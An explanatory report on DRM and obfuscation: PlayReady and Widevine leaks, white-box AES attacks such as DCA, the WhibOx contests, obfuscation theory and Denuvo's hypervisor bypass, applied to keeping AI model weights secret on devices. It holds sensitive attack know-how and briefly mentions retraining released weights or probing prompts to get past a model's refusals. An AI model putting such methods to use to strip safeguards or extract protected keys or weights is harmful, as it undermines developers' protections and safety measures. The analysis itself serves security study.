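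In July 2025 someone published lists of SL2000 and SL3000 PlayReady certificates on GitHub. According to TorrentFreak's *PlayReady DRM Leak Triggers Microsoft Takedown and Amazon Account Suspensions*, pirates could use the SL3000 certificates to decrypt films in 4K. Microsoft had the SL3000 list and two copies of it taken down. The SL2000 list was still online when TorrentFreak wrote, although Microsoft (2024) had sent GitHub a notice about similar SL2000 collections seven months earlier. Amazon suspended the accounts of customers who used leaked certificates.

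Microsoft released an update to its licence-server software on 4 September 2025 and gave its partners six months to install it, according to *PlayReady API*, the release notes from Axinom, which runs licence servers. The notes give no reason for the deadline, so any connection with the leak is a guess.

### What the licence server can refuse

Unlike a disc's media key block, a licence server can deny a device access to films released years ago as well as new ones. According to Axinom's *DRM Announcements*, Widevine revokes individual devices every day, and once a month it revokes whole series of devices or downgrades them to a lower security level. A downgraded phone can still play films, but the service may send it only the low-resolution version. Services can also drop old hardware altogether. Netflix ended support for some older Samsung, Roku and Vizio devices after 1 December 2019 because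 of DRM, as Peters explains in *Here's why Netflix is ditching some older Samsung, Roku, and Vizio devices* (2019).

For desktop browsers, Google sends out a new decryption module and then shuts off all the old ones. It allowed six weeks between these steps in 2022, and 11 or 12 weeks in each of the three rounds from August 2024 to January 2026. The later intervals are about as long as the notice AACS LA had to give manufacturers, but most browsers update themselves, so customers are rarely aware of the change. In the 2024 round, a service that still had customers on Windows 7 or 8 could override the revocation if it accepted the risk that people would copy its films through a module with known flaws.

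Servers can also limit how widely one account is shared. Apple's FairPlay system can give each playing device a temporary slot, and playback stops if the app doesn't renew it.

All these measures depend on a lost identity being hard for a pirate to replace, which was not the case with PlayReady. In August 2024, the set-top-box certificate that Security Explorations had used against CANAL+ was revoked, two years after Microsoft had learned of it. The lab got its program working again in less than an hour by substituting an identity that Microsoft had issued to a Windows PC. The CANAL+ server accepted it because all these certificates lead back to the same root key and the server did not check the type of device. Hundreds of millions of Windows machines have such identities.

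Security Explorations' *PlayReady Activation protocol issues (weak auth / fake client identities)* (2025) reports that Microsoft's service would also issue new identities to machines that did not exist, and the lab found no limit on how many. Pirates could therefore request PlayReady identities without needing an industry master secret, which they had needed to forge HDCP identities.

Expiry times have a similar weakness, because the user's own device has to enforce them. In the lab's tests, Netflix's licences lasted 10 hours and HBO Max's six. But when the lab requested the same films again weeks later, the content keys had not changed, so a key copied in the first hour would still have worked. Satellite television operators change the key every ten seconds, and key sharing has still been a serious problem for them. Delaune and colleagues found that Widevine did not reliably enforce the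 expiry of renewed licences. In *Narrowbeer*, Roudot and Sabt (2025) replayed a single Widevine licence on several different desktop computers. Their method can produce licences that never expire, which people without a subscription could use.

It is also unclear how often services can tell that an identity is stolen. Security Explorations claims that neither Microsoft nor the platforms can detect this, yet Amazon did suspend accounts. The two may be compatible, because Amazon could compare its customers' certificates with a public list on GitHub but would have no such list for keys that an attacker had extracted and kept private.

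### Why copies still appear

Pirates still copy most of what these systems protect. TorrentFreak's *DRM-Free OnlyFans Downloads See Widevine Project Nuked From GitHub*, published in April 2025, states that Widevine-protected films and programmes reach pirate sites almost without exception. The speed is less certain. Streaming Media's *License-Layer Security* mentions titles appearing days after release, but it gives no measurements and argues for buying additional protection. 4K video has not been safe either. In January 2022, the film studios' trade association complained to GitHub about programs with names like "Netflix-4K-Script" (TorrentFreak, 2022).

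The economics favour the pirate. A subscription costs perhaps €10 to €15 a month, and one dishonest subscriber is enough to supply everyone.

The pirate can also get a film from several places, and the defender has to protect all of them. In an article for the hacker magazine Phrack, Buchanan lists five: a camera pointed at the screen, the HDMI cable, the decrypted video before decompression, the content keys, and the secrets inside the decryption module. Ruoyu Wang and others had shown in 2013 that stealing keys was unnecessary. Their program tracked data as it moved between areas of memory during playback, found the point where it was no longer encrypted, and saved it from there. It worked on Netflix, Amazon, Hulu and Spotify.

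Thirteen years later this approach still works. *Defective by Design* (Roudot and Sabt, 2026), presented in August 2026, describes an attack that saves anything Widevine protects on Windows and Linux desktops. The module has to pass its output to the browser, and the attack intercepts it there without touching the obfuscated code. The audio is decrypted but still compressed at that point, and under a common configuration the video is too, so the attacker gets the original file. In other configurations the module outputs decoded frames, which the attacker can compress again with almost no loss of quality.

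### From films to weights

Anyone who can record a film as it plays gets a copy of the film, but recording a model's answers does not give a copy of its weights. Someone who records many answers can use them to train an imitation, but this takes work and the imitation will usually be worse. A camera, a tapped cable and Roudot and Sabt's attack would therefore all fail to extract the weights. A developer also would not need L1's protected path to the screen. A design like L2, which keeps the secrets inside a TEE and lets the output leave freely, is weak for films but could suit a model well.

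A model's weights are harder to keep inside the TEE than a content key, because the key is 16 bytes long and the weights may run to gigabytes. If the developer leaves the weights in ordinary memory instead, an attacker can do what Wang's program did and look for the place where they are no longer encrypted.

The developer also loses most of what the licence server provides. A streaming service decides whether to grant a licence for each film, and refusing one withholds a film the attacker doesn't have yet. A phone that runs a model offline needs permission only once, when it first receives the model. The developer could require a new licence every week, which would let it cut off customers who stopped paying, but each licence would unlock the same weights. An attacker who extracted them in the first week would not need another licence, so the developer couldn't stop the attacker by refusing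 one. The developer also wouldn't see the unusual pattern of requests that might lead a streaming service to suspend an account.

The developer could treat models the way the streaming services treat resolution, sending a small model to ordinary devices and a better one only to devices with a strong TEE. This would limit what an attacker gets from the weakest devices, but breaking a single strong device would still release the better model. Or the developer could keep the best model on its own servers, which may be the ultimate copy protection for software, according to *Copyright and DRM*.

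Widevine used to let desktop browsers store licences for offline viewing. According to Axinom's notices, Google would remove this feature from Chrome in September 2025, leaving only licences that last for a single playback. The notices don't explain the decision. A developer that puts a model on a laptop for offline use would be relying on the kind of stored permission that Widevine no longer allows in desktop Chrome.

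## White-box cryptography and obfuscation: public contests and proofs

Widevine L3, like many mobile payment apps, hides its keys with white-box cryptography. Commercial products give poor evidence of how long such code can resist attack, because vendors keep their designs secret and attackers often don't disclose their successes, so public contests are a better source. Theorists have also proved some limits on what obfuscation can achieve.

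### Turning a cipher into tables

In 2002 Stanley Chow and three colleagues proposed the first white-box version of AES, the standard cipher that Blu-ray also uses. AES scrambles 16 bytes at a time in ten rounds. A round combines each byte with a byte of key material using XOR, looks up the result in a public table called the S-box, and mixes the bytes. An ordinary AES program keeps the key in memory, where an attacker can look for it.

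Chow and colleagues built the key into the tables. For a key byte k, one table lists S(x ⊕ k) for all 256 values of the input x, so the program no longer needs k. But the table still reveals k, because its first entry, for x = 0, is S(k), and anyone can look that up in the public S-box to find k. They therefore shuffled the outputs of each table with a secret rearrangement, called an encoding, and built the next table to undo it. *ECDSA White-Box Implementations* (Barbu, Beullens and colleagues, 2022) describes the general method, in which each table undoes the previous encoding, performs an operation and applies a new encoding in a single lookup.

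In a small example with the numbers 0 to 3, step 1 adds a secret number, 3, and keeps the remainder after division by 4. Step 2 is a public table that turns 0, 1, 2, 3 into 1, 3, 0, 2. The encoding between the steps turns 0, 1, 2, 3 into 2, 0, 3, 1.

| Input | Plain value after step 1 | Encoded value after step 1 | Final output of both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
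| 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

An attacker who sees only the first encoded table (1, 2, 0, 3) learns nothing about the secret number, because every possible secret number could produce this table under some encoding. Chow's encoded tables had this property too, so an attacker had to study several together.

### Recovering the key from the tables

Olivier Billet, Henri Gilbert and Charaf Ech-Chatbi did this in 2004. The encodings between tables have to cancel out, or the program would give wrong answers. Billet and colleagues therefore combined the tables in a round into one unit, which left only the encodings at the round's beginning and end.

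They removed the encodings at the beginning by comparing outputs. Suppose the attacker varies one input byte, x, and holds the other bytes fixed. An output byte then has the form Q(g(x) ⊕ c), where g covers everything that happens to x early in the round, including the key and the S-box, Q is the encoding at the end, and c is a constant that depends on the other bytes. If the attacker changes one of those other bytes, the output becomes Q(g(x) ⊕ d), with a new constant d. The attacker lists both outputs for all 256 values of x and pairs them by x. Wherever the first list has y, the second has Q(Q⁻¹(y) ⊕ c ⊕ d), which no longer contains g.

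Repeating this with other constants gives 256 such rules, each of which is an XOR with a constant, disguised by the same Q. XORs follow regular patterns (for example, doing the same one twice restores the original value), and an attacker can use these patterns to recover most of Q. The attacker can then use the public structure of AES to recover the rest of Q, and then the key. The attack takes at most about a billion steps, which is very little work for a PC.

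Cryptographers proposed many more designs, and others broke them, some soon afterwards and some years later. Zhou and colleagues exploited a similar weakness in disguised model weights.

### Finding the key without understanding the code

Companies responded by keeping their designs secret, so that an attacker would not know which tables to join. In 2016 Joppe Bos and colleagues published differential computation analysis (DCA), which made this secrecy much less useful. An extended account, *White-Box Cryptography* (Bos, Hubain and colleagues, 2017), describes DCA as needing neither knowledge of the tables nor laborious reverse engineering.

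DCA adapts a method for finding a smartcard's key by measuring the card's power consumption. Power measurements are noisy, but someone who runs a program on their own computer can record the values it computes exactly. *Defeating State-of-the-Art White-Box Countermeasures with Advanced Gray-Box Attacks* (Goubin, Rivain and Wang, 2020) describes the steps.

1. The attacker runs the program on many known inputs and records the values it computes, using dynamic instrumentation (observation code inserted into the running program).
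2. They guess part of the key, usually one byte, and calculate a value that the cipher would produce early on if the guess were right.
3. They calculate how strongly this prediction correlates with the recorded value at each point in the run.
4. They repeat this for every guess and choose the one with the highest correlation.

An AES-128 key has 16 bytes, each with 256 possible values. Recovering the bytes one at a time takes 4,096 guesses, whereas trying whole keys could take 2¹²⁸.

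A toy cipher takes inputs from 0 to 7 and has a secret key from 0 to 3. It XORs the input with the key and looks up the result in a public table, which gives 1 for 3, 5, 6 and 7, and 0 for the rest. The program stores the table's output in a disguised form. The attacker runs the program on all eight inputs and finds that one recorded bit takes the values 1 1 0 0 1 1 0 1.

| Key guess | Predicted bits for inputs 0 to 7 | Matches | Correlation |
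|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 0 0 1 0 1 1 1 | 3 of 8 | −0.26 |
| 1 | 0 0 1 0 1 0 1 1 | 3 of 8 | −0.26 |
| 2 | 0 1 0 0 1 1 0 1 | 7 of 8 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 1 0 0 0 1 1 1 0 | 5 of 8 | 0.26 |

The key is 2, even though the disguise changed one of the eight bits. A real attacker doesn't know where the program stores the value, so they test every recorded position and need more runs to rule out coincidences.

Random encodings usually leave some correlation with the original values. Chow's tables used small encodings, some of only 4 bits, and a 4-bit encoding is a shuffling of 16 values. One bit of the original value and one bit of the encoded value are uncorrelated only if they agree for exactly 8 of the 16 values, which happens in 4,900 out of 12,870 equally likely arrangements, or 38%. In the other 62%, the encoded bit reveals some information about the original one.

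Designers then borrowed a smartcard defence called masking, which splits each sensitive value into shares that give the value when XORed together. All but one of the shares should be random. But the machine's owner can switch off any outside source of randomness, as Bos and Michiels of the chipmaker NXP point out, so the program has to derive its "random" numbers from its input.

Simple masking fails for another reason. The attacker can guess part of the key, predict the hidden value in each run, and solve a system of equations to find which recorded values XOR to the prediction. With 1,000 recorded values and 1,020 runs, a wrong guess has at most about a one in a million chance of fitting. The attack still works if the value is split into more shares, as long as the recording contains all of them.

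Alex Biryukov and Aleksei Udovenko of the University of Luxembourg proposed hiding a bit x in three shares with x = ab ⊕ c, a relation those equations cannot express. But c equals x three-quarters of the time, whenever a and b are not both 1, so DCA can find it. They therefore suggested combining both kinds of masking, and programs built this way became the strongest entries in the public contests.

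### The WhibOx contests

The WhibOx contests run alongside CHES, a conference on cryptographic hardware and embedded systems. Designers submit C source code containing a secret key of their choice, and the organisers publish the code for anyone to attack. Designers and attackers may both stay anonymous and keep their methods secret. A program earns points for each day it remains unbroken. Under the rules in WhibOx's *CHES 2017 Capture the Flag Challenge* (2017), a program that lasted n days earned n(n + 1)/2 points, so the winner's 406 points correspond to 28 days.

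| Year | Algorithm | Entries | Unbroken at the close | Longest survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | AES | 94 | 0 | 28 days |
| 2019 | AES | 27 | 3 | About 51 days |
| 2021 | ECDSA | 97 | 0 | 35 hours |
| 2024 | ECDSA | 47 | 0 | Almost 5 days |

Only 13 of the 94 entries in the CHES 2017 contest lasted more than a day. Alpirez Bock and Treff (2020), in *Security Assessment of White-Box Design Submissions of the CHES 2017 CTF Challenge*, found that most entries were broken within a few hours. Biryukov and Udovenko wrote the winning entry, which Goubin and three colleagues broke after extensive reverse engineering.

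In 2019 Biryukov and Udovenko also wrote all three programs that were still unbroken when the contest closed. Goubin and colleagues later broke them by tracing which recorded values depended on which others, which led them to the shares without having to try every combination. The organisers had offered bonus points for decrypting messages without finding the key, but according to WhibOx (2019), everyone who decrypted a message had already broken the program completely.

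The organisers then switched to ECDSA, an algorithm for digital signatures. Each ECDSA signature needs a fresh secret number, the nonce, and anyone who learns it can calculate the signing key. Using the same nonce for two different messages also reveals the key. As a white-box program can't rely on outside randomness, designers had to calculate the nonce from the message, and many did this badly. Barbu and colleagues ran automatic attacks on the 2021 entries. They broke 60% by trying 32,896 simple inputs and looking for repeated nonces, 72% by using mathematical attacks on partly predictable nonces, and 32% just by logging the numbers that the programs passed to a standard maths library. Many entries were vulnerable to more than one attack.

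WhibOx lists no contest after 2024.

### How much the contests prove

Attackers eventually broke all 265 entries, although the 2021 and 2024 contests offered only $2,000 each in prizes. This is strong evidence that software alone can't keep the key of a standard algorithm secret for long from people who want to find it. The results are less useful for predicting how long a commercial product would resist attack.

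One reason is that the contests excluded most of the help a product might use. The 2024 edition of WhibOx's *Competition Rules* allowed plain C and one maths library, blocked almost all requests to the operating system, and limited programs to 50 MB and ten seconds per signature. The contests did not test measures a payment app can use, such as keeping part of its secret in a TEE, checking with a server before each payment, or replacing its key every week. They also attracted both weak and strong entries, so how long the best program survived is more informative than the share broken on the first day.

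The short deadlines could also make a program look more secure than it was. A program submitted on the last day in 2019 had to survive only 20 days to finish unbroken, and many designers submitted just before the deadline. A few weeks of protection may be useful to a game publisher, whose obfuscation has to hold only while the game is selling well, but a model developer can learn very little from a program surviving 20 days about whether weights would stay secret for two years.

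### Copying the program instead of the key

An attacker may not need the key. *How Not to Protect Your IP* (2021), a study of encryption for chip designs, distinguishes key extraction from code-lifting, in which the attacker copies the protected program and runs it unchanged. It warns that a scheme that resists only key extraction may offer no security. For example, a pirate with a working copy of a film decryptor can decrypt films without seeing its key.

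Some designers make lifted code less useful by having it accept only disguised inputs, which another part of the app or a server prepares. Others make the program so large that copying it off a device takes a long time and might attract attention. The large size could hinder malware that must send the program over a network, but not the device's owner, who can take as long as they like.

Code-lifting is a worse problem for a model than for a film decryptor, because the lifted model is itself the product. The theory of obfuscation addresses how to protect the weights from inspection, which is a separate task from preventing people from copying a runnable model.

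### Why no obfuscator works for every program

Ideally, someone who has an obfuscated program would learn nothing from it except what they could learn by choosing inputs and seeing the outputs. Cryptographers call this black-box obfuscation, because the user might as well have the program in a sealed box. In 2001 Boaz Barak and colleagues proved that no obfuscator can do this for every program, by constructing programs that reveal a secret to anyone who has the code, however scrambled it is.

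Here is a simplified version. The program contains two random 128-bit numbers, a and b, and a secret message. It has two modes.

- In mode 1 the user enters a number. The program returns b if the number is a, and otherwise returns 0.
- In mode 2 the user enters another program. The first program runs it on the number a. If the result is b, it prints the secret message, and otherwise it returns 0.

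Someone who can use this program only over the internet will almost certainly never see the message. In mode 1 they would have to guess a, and a trillion guesses would give them less than one chance in 10²⁶. In mode 2 they would need a program that turns a into b, but they know neither number.

Someone who has the code can enter a copy of the program, set to mode 1, into mode 2. The copy turns a into b, so the message appears. They don't have to understand the code or undo any of the obfuscation, because the obfuscated program must still do everything that the original did. (The full proof needs extra steps, for example to deal with programs that can accept only inputs shorter than their own code.)

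The theorem rules out a universal method, but it doesn't show that AES or a language model is impossible to obfuscate. Barak and colleagues designed their programs to reveal their secrets when given their own code as input, and most programs don't do this. Some simple programs are easy to protect. For example, a password checker can store only a scrambled version of the password and compare it with a scrambled version of what the user types.

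Under a standard cryptographic assumption, Barak and colleagues also showed that black-box obfuscation is impossible for some neural networks of a simple kind, with a fixed number of layers and units that add up their inputs and switch on above a threshold. Developers therefore can't expect a method that works for every network, though one might still exist for the networks they actually train.

### Indistinguishability obfuscation

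Barak and colleagues also proposed a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation. Two programs can be the same size and give the same output for every input but calculate it differently, for example as (x + 1)² or as x² + 2x + 1. An indistinguishability obfuscator scrambles such programs so that nobody with a realistic amount of computing power can tell which one they have been given.

This is easy for tiny programs, because the obfuscator can print a list of every input and its output. Two equivalent programs produce the same list, so nobody can tell from the list which one it came from. A program with 20-bit inputs needs about a million entries. But AES with a fixed key would need 2¹²⁸, and a language model that chooses from 128,000 word fragments would need about 10⁵¹ just for prompts of ten fragments. It is hard to get the same guarantee without listing every input.

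Earlier proposals relied on new and poorly understood mathematical assumptions, and other cryptographers broke many of them. In 2021 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai gave a construction that is secure if several better-studied problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. It works for any program, and the computation it requires grows only polynomially with the program's size, which counts as efficient in theory. It still requires far too much computation for practical use. A large quantum computer could easily solve one of the problems, so this construction might not keep a secret permanently.

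### Obfuscating a neural network

Indistinguishability obfuscation, as defined, guarantees less protection for weights than it seems to. A developer can reorder the neurons in a layer without changing the model's outputs, as long as the next layer's weights are reordered to match. The obfuscator would hide which order the developer had used, but any of these orders would work equally well for a thief.

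More encouragingly, Shafi Goldwasser and Guy Rothblum showed in 2007 that anything someone can learn from a program after indistinguishability obfuscation could also be learned from any equivalent program of similar size. So if a model can be written in a way that lets people run it but not usefully inspect or retrain it, this kind of obfuscation would protect it at least as well. It is unclear whether a trained language model can be written this way.

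Even if it can, the thief could still copy the obfuscated model, run it and train an imitation on its answers, which no obfuscation can hide.

The developer would still gain something from preventing retraining. A common worry about released weights is that people can retrain a model to answer requests it was trained to refuse. With only the obfuscated program, they would have to look for prompts that bypassed the refusals, which might be harder than retraining. But they could try prompts indefinitely, and the developer could not fix the weaknesses they found.

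Chow's less demanding method doesn't work well for weights either. Suppose a developer replaced each one-byte weight with a table listing its product with each of the 256 possible values of a one-byte input. At two bytes per product, each table would take 512 bytes, so a model with eight billion weights would grow from 8 GB to about 4 TB, even without tables for the additions. A phone would have to read a large part of those tables for every word fragment it produced.

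Extracting model weights would probably be easier than extracting the keys in the contests. An AES key with one wrong bit is useless, but a model with slightly wrong weights may work almost as well as the original. The arithmetic is also simpler. If a neuron computes 3a + 5b, two recordings of a, b and the result are usually enough to work out the 3 and the 5. For a layer with 4,096 inputs, 4,096 sufficiently different recordings reveal all its weights, apart from rounding errors. Encodings would complicate this, but they would have to withstand the kinds of attack that broke the encodings and masks in white-box AES.

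No practical scheme can yet keep billions of weights permanently secret on a user's device. One may be possible in principle, since nobody has proved that such weights must eventually leak, and the mathematics of obfuscation has advanced a long way since 2001. Even with such a scheme, a developer would still need something outside the program to stop people from running copies. A secret key that the model needs to start up won't do this if the thief can copy the key as well.

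## Denuvo and the first weeks of a PC game's sales

A program whose key stayed hidden for a month would have won three of the four WhibOx contests. A month of protection can be worth millions of dollars to the publisher of an expensive PC game, because most of the game's revenue arrives soon after release. Denuvo Anti-Tamper, made by an Austrian company also called Denuvo, is the best-known product that provides this kind of delay. It first appeared in September 2014 in the football game *FIFA 15*, and the security company Irdeto bought its maker in 2018.

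### A licence for one PC

Tom's Hardware's *A brief history of Denuvo DRM and the new hypervisor bypass* describes Denuvo as a system of hardware fingerprints, limited activations and repeated checks.

1. When the player first starts the game, the game reads details of the PC's processor and other hardware, which together make up a fingerprint.
2. The game sends the fingerprint to Denuvo's server. If the player has a valid copy and hasn't activated it on too many machines, the server returns a licence token that works only with that fingerprint.
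3. During play, code scattered through the game keeps reading the hardware and checking it against the token.

The hobbyists who beat floppy-disk protection simply deleted the checks. A designer can prevent this by making the game need the result of each check. Suppose a character should start with 100 health points. Instead of storing 100, the game stores 137 and subtracts a number that it calculates from the token and the hardware. On the buyer's PC this number is 37. On a friend's PC it might be 52, and the character would start with 85 points. If a cracker deletes the check, the game has nothing to subtract. The cracker has to work out that the result should be 100, write that into the program, and repeat the job everywhere else the game uses the trick. (A real check would be much more complicated, and a wrong result would probably crash the game.)

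Denuvo also makes these places hard to find and read. It translates some of the game's functions into instructions for an invented processor, and adds a virtual machine to the game to run them. A cracker's usual tools can't decode these instructions, so the cracker must work out what each one does. A group called RUNE removed the protection from *Assassin's Creed Mirage* in September 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Denuvo cracking group DenuvOwO reportedly disbands* lists what RUNE took out: 200 Denuvo virtual-machine cores, 34 functions virtualised with another product called VMProtect, 261 obfuscated functions, and 25,000 functions that the protection had moved around. The main program file shrank from 496 MB to 102 MB.

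Crackers have to break each game separately, because Denuvo's checks are in different places in each game and depend on that game's code, but they can reuse some of their tools. In March 2026 an anonymous cracker called voices38 announced that their tools for the 2024 version of Denuvo were ready and that the 2025 version would be next, according to GSMinfo's *Куди зник voices38, найвідоміший зламувач Denuvo* (2026).

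### From one day to several years

How long a game's protection lasted depended a great deal on when the game came out.

| Period | How long Denuvo typically held |
|---|---|
| 2014 | About a month |
| 2016 to early 2017 | About a year and a half with few successful attacks |
| Late 2017 | Sometimes a day |
| 2018 | Weeks or months |
| 2019 | Much less, after a full crack of the new version |
| 2020 to 2025 | Most games never cracked |
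| 2026 | Often hours |

Most of these figures come from Tom's Hardware. PC Gamer's *Denuvo brings legal action against one of its biggest enemies* adds that the Chinese group 3DM gave up cracking games in early 2016 because of Denuvo, and that the protection on *Middle-earth: Shadow of War* lasted one day in late 2017. It lasted much longer on *Mortal Kombat 1*, a 2023 game. Notebookcheck reported that crackers removed Denuvo from it and several other older titles in September 2026.

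The long quiet period after 2020 may have been due as much to a shortage of crackers as to the strength of the software. Apparently only two people were trying to crack new versions of Denuvo in those years, first Empress and then voices38. The work takes rare skill and a lot of time, and pays little. If a few more people with the right skills had taken it up, the same software might have looked much weaker.

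### What a crack costs the publisher

William Volckmann, a research associate at the University of North Carolina, tried to measure what the delay is worth in *Revenue effects of Denuvo digital rights management on PC video games*, published in the journal *Entertainment Computing*. The study covers 86 Denuvo games released on Steam, the main online shop for PC games, between September 2014 and the end of 2022, according to KitGuru's *Study shows Denuvo is only effective up to 12 weeks after release*. Volckmann didn't have sales figures, so he estimated them from the numbers of user reviews and players.

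Slashdot's *The True Cost of Game Piracy* summarises a study which found that a crack in the first week costs a game about 20% of its revenue, and a crack after six weeks about 5%. After twelve weeks the loss is close to zero. The loss shrinks because a crack can only replace sales that the publisher hasn't made yet, and few remain by then.

The 20% and 5% figures fit a rule that the loss halves every two and a half weeks. The rule gives about 1% at week twelve, which agrees with Volckmann's result. The table applies this rule to a game that would earn $50 million if nobody cracked it. The other rows are interpolations.

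| Week of the crack | Revenue lost | Loss on a $50 million game |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | $10 million |
| 3½ | 10% | $5 million |
| 6 | 5% | $2.5 million |
| 8½ | 2.5% | $1.25 million |
| 12 | About 1% | About $0.5 million |

Delaying the crack from week one to week six saves this publisher $7.5 million. Delaying it another six weeks saves only $2 million more, and any delay beyond that saves at most another $500,000.

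Press accounts differ on the average revenue loss. Slashdot reports 19%, while heise online's *Games* reports a mean of 15% and a median of 20% over the first twelve weeks. The mean is below the median, which suggests that some games lost much less than the typical one, so a publisher shouldn't count on saving a fifth of its revenue.

### Is the date of a crack random?

Suppose two games each sell 100,000 copies in their first week and 50,000 in their second. Crackers break game A's protection at the start of the third week, but not game B's. If B sells 25,000 copies that week and A sells 20,000, the crack appears to have reduced A's sales by 5,000 copies, or 20%. This estimate is right only if A would also have sold 25,000 copies without the crack.

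Volckmann therefore relied on "the randomness with which Denuvo is cracked", in a passage TweakTown quotes. If crack dates were random, games cracked early would on average be like those cracked late, and any later difference in sales would come from the cracks. The real dates aren't strictly random, but they may be close enough if whatever determines them is unrelated to sales.

Denuvo's history partly supports this assumption. A publisher that released a game in 2016 probably got months of protection, while one that released a game in late 2017 might have got a day, and neither could have known this when it planned the release.

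But other differences between the games could still distort the result. Tom's Hardware reports that integrating Denuvo well takes effort from developers at the busiest point in a project. A studio with plenty of money and time might do this better and also make a game that keeps selling for longer. Its game would then be cracked later and sell better even if piracy had no effect, so the study would overstate the loss. On the other hand, crackers might target games with growing audiences first. These games would have sold unusually well without a crack, so comparing them with other games would understate the loss.

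Reviews and player counts could also be misleading measures of sales. If 2% of buyers normally write a review, but a dispute about DRM increases this to 2.5%, the number of reviews rises by a quarter with no extra sales. A crack might start such a dispute, so the error may not be the same before and after the crack.

### Paying customers bear some of the cost

All 86 games in the sample had Denuvo, so the study can estimate how much revenue a publisher loses when the protection fails early, but not how much the publisher would have earned without it. The FPS Review's *Piracy Causes a 20% Drop in Game Revenue, Denuvo DRM Research Finds* also applies the 20% figure to games that launch without protection. Piracy may well cost those games about as much, since people can copy them from the first day. But their publishers save Denuvo's fees and the integration work, and keep customers who refuse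 to buy games with DRM.

It is unclear how many customers refuse to buy games with Denuvo. RSM's *Studie* mentions research at the Rotterdam School of Management suggesting that these games get worse ratings than games without it. This is weak evidence that Denuvo lowers ratings, because Denuvo is used mostly on expensive games from large publishers, which players may judge more harshly anyway.

Denuvo clearly inconveniences paying customers in some ways that pirates with a fully cracked copy avoid. It limits activations and requires the game to contact a server from time to time. If the servers shut down, a game that still depends on them will stop working.

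Players also complain that the checks slow games down, which Denuvo denies. PC Gamer thought in 2018 that some of these complaints were dubious. Tom's Hardware reported that the average frame rate in *Assassin's Creed Mirage* rose by 15% and the minimum by 76% after RUNE stripped the game's protection. However, these results are for one game on one powerful PC, and RUNE had removed VMProtect as well as Denuvo.

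Volckmann concluded that publishers could remove Denuvo after the first three months and lose very little. Several have done so, including the publishers of *Resident Evil Village* and *Monster Hunter World*. This may also save them money, since Denuvo reportedly charges for each month or each activation. Others removed it around the time of release, as with *Doom Eternal*, which suggests that they no longer expected much from it. Film studios could not do the same with Blu-ray, because the protection on a disc was permanent.

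### Changing the readings instead of the game

In December 2025, a collective called MKDev released a new kind of attack for *Persona 5 Royal*, with documents explaining it. The attack puts a hypervisor underneath Windows and leaves the game mostly intact, whereas a traditional crack changes the game's code so that it no longer needs a valid licence.

Processors run programs at different privilege levels, called rings. Ordinary programs, including Denuvo, run in ring 3, and the kernel runs in ring 0. A hypervisor has more control than either, so people often call its level ring −1. It can intercept certain processor instructions that a game uses to read hardware details, and return false results. Denuvo cannot inspect the hardware independently, because every reading it takes passes through the layers below it.

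In the example of the health points, a cracker had to find every place where the game stored 137 and work out that the result should be 100. With a hypervisor, a pirate can make the friend's PC return the same readings as the buyer's. The calculation then gives 37, and the character gets 100 points. The pirate doesn't have to remove any checks, and even those nobody has found will give the right result. Obfuscation makes it hard to see what the game does with its readings, but this doesn't matter much to someone who can falsify them.

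The work also carries over from one game to the next, because games from different publishers read the same kinds of hardware details. Other people soon adapted MKDev's method, beginning with *Borderlands 4*. Capcom released *Resident Evil Requiem* on 27 February 2026, and a bypassed copy was available within hours (one hour, according to Tom's Hardware). *Crimson Desert* and *Life is Strange: Reunion* were bypassed on their release days, and the method also worked on older games such as *Assassin's Creed Shadows*, as TorrentFreak reported at the end of March.

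By late April, pirates had cracked or bypassed every single-player game known to use Denuvo, apart from some virtual-reality titles, according to HotHardware. In *Denuvo may have reached the end*, Maruccia traces the claim to a list kept by CrackWatch, a Reddit forum, and to FitGirl, who compresses and redistributes pirated games. Pirates have a reason to exaggerate, but other forum users could easily check whether a listed game worked.

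### What players gave up to use the bypass

Windows normally prevents people from installing this kind of hypervisor. Players therefore had to turn off several of its defences, which Irdeto listed for TorrentFreak:

- driver signature enforcement, which blocks drivers without an approved digital signature (drivers are programs that run with the kernel's privileges);
- virtualisation-based security, which uses Microsoft's own hypervisor to keep sensitive parts of Windows separate from the rest;
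- hypervisor-enforced code integrity, which uses that separation to stop unapproved code from running in the kernel.

The earliest versions also required players to turn off Secure Boot, which checks the software that starts the computer, and to use a tool that altered the start-up process.

The player then installed a hypervisor written by anonymous pirates, which could read or change anything on the machine. Irdeto had a commercial reason to stress the danger, but the pirates warned about it too. The administrator of CS.RIN.RU, the forum where much of the work took place, pointed out that a bug in even an honestly written hypervisor could give an attacker complete and undetectable control. The hypervisor's makers supplied scripts to turn the defences back on after the player had finished, though Tom's Hardware doubted that many people would bother. TorrentFreak knew of no major incident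 by the end of March.

The bypass was also unstable on many PCs with Intel processors, where players sometimes had to make further risky changes. FitGirl at first refused to distribute bypassed games, but agreed once players could leave Secure Boot on. FitGirl also promised to replace them with traditionally cracked versions when those appeared.

Because of these drawbacks, Denuvo may have kept some of its value for *Requiem*. About six weeks after release, voices38 produced a full crack that didn't require players to disable anything in Windows, as DSOGaming reported. Suppose that 30% of the people who would have pirated the game were willing to use the bypass on the first day, and the rest waited for the crack. On the $50 million game in the table, the first group would cost the publisher $3 million and the second $1.75 million, or $4.75 million in total instead of $10 million. The 30%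 is a guess, and some players who disliked the risk may have bought the game after a week instead of waiting.

Some later games lost even this advantage. voices38 cracked *LEGO Batman: Legacy of the Dark Knight* on its release day in May 2026. *Lego Batman Is The First Day One Denuvo Game Cracked In 2026* (Flores, 2026) counts it as that year's first day-one crack because the earlier day-one copies had been bypasses.

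### Irdeto's countermeasures

In March Irdeto promised updated protection for the affected games. It said the update wouldn't slow the games down and that it had no plans to move Denuvo into the kernel or below it. But software running in ring 3 has difficulty telling whether a hypervisor is falsifying the readings it gets. TorrentFreak suggested that Denuvo might look for unusual processor identifiers or measure how long certain instructions take, since intercepting them adds a delay. Whoever controls the hypervisor may be able to falsify those measurements too. Blocking every hypervisor would also block many ordinary Windows PCs, which run Microsoft's.

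Denuvo could also make licences expire sooner. By late April, some games had reportedly begun to require a new online check every 14 days. Corsetti (2026) argued in *Denuvo bolsters DRM in Steam games, even as hypervisor achieves piracy milestone* that this would trouble buyers with unreliable internet more than pirates.

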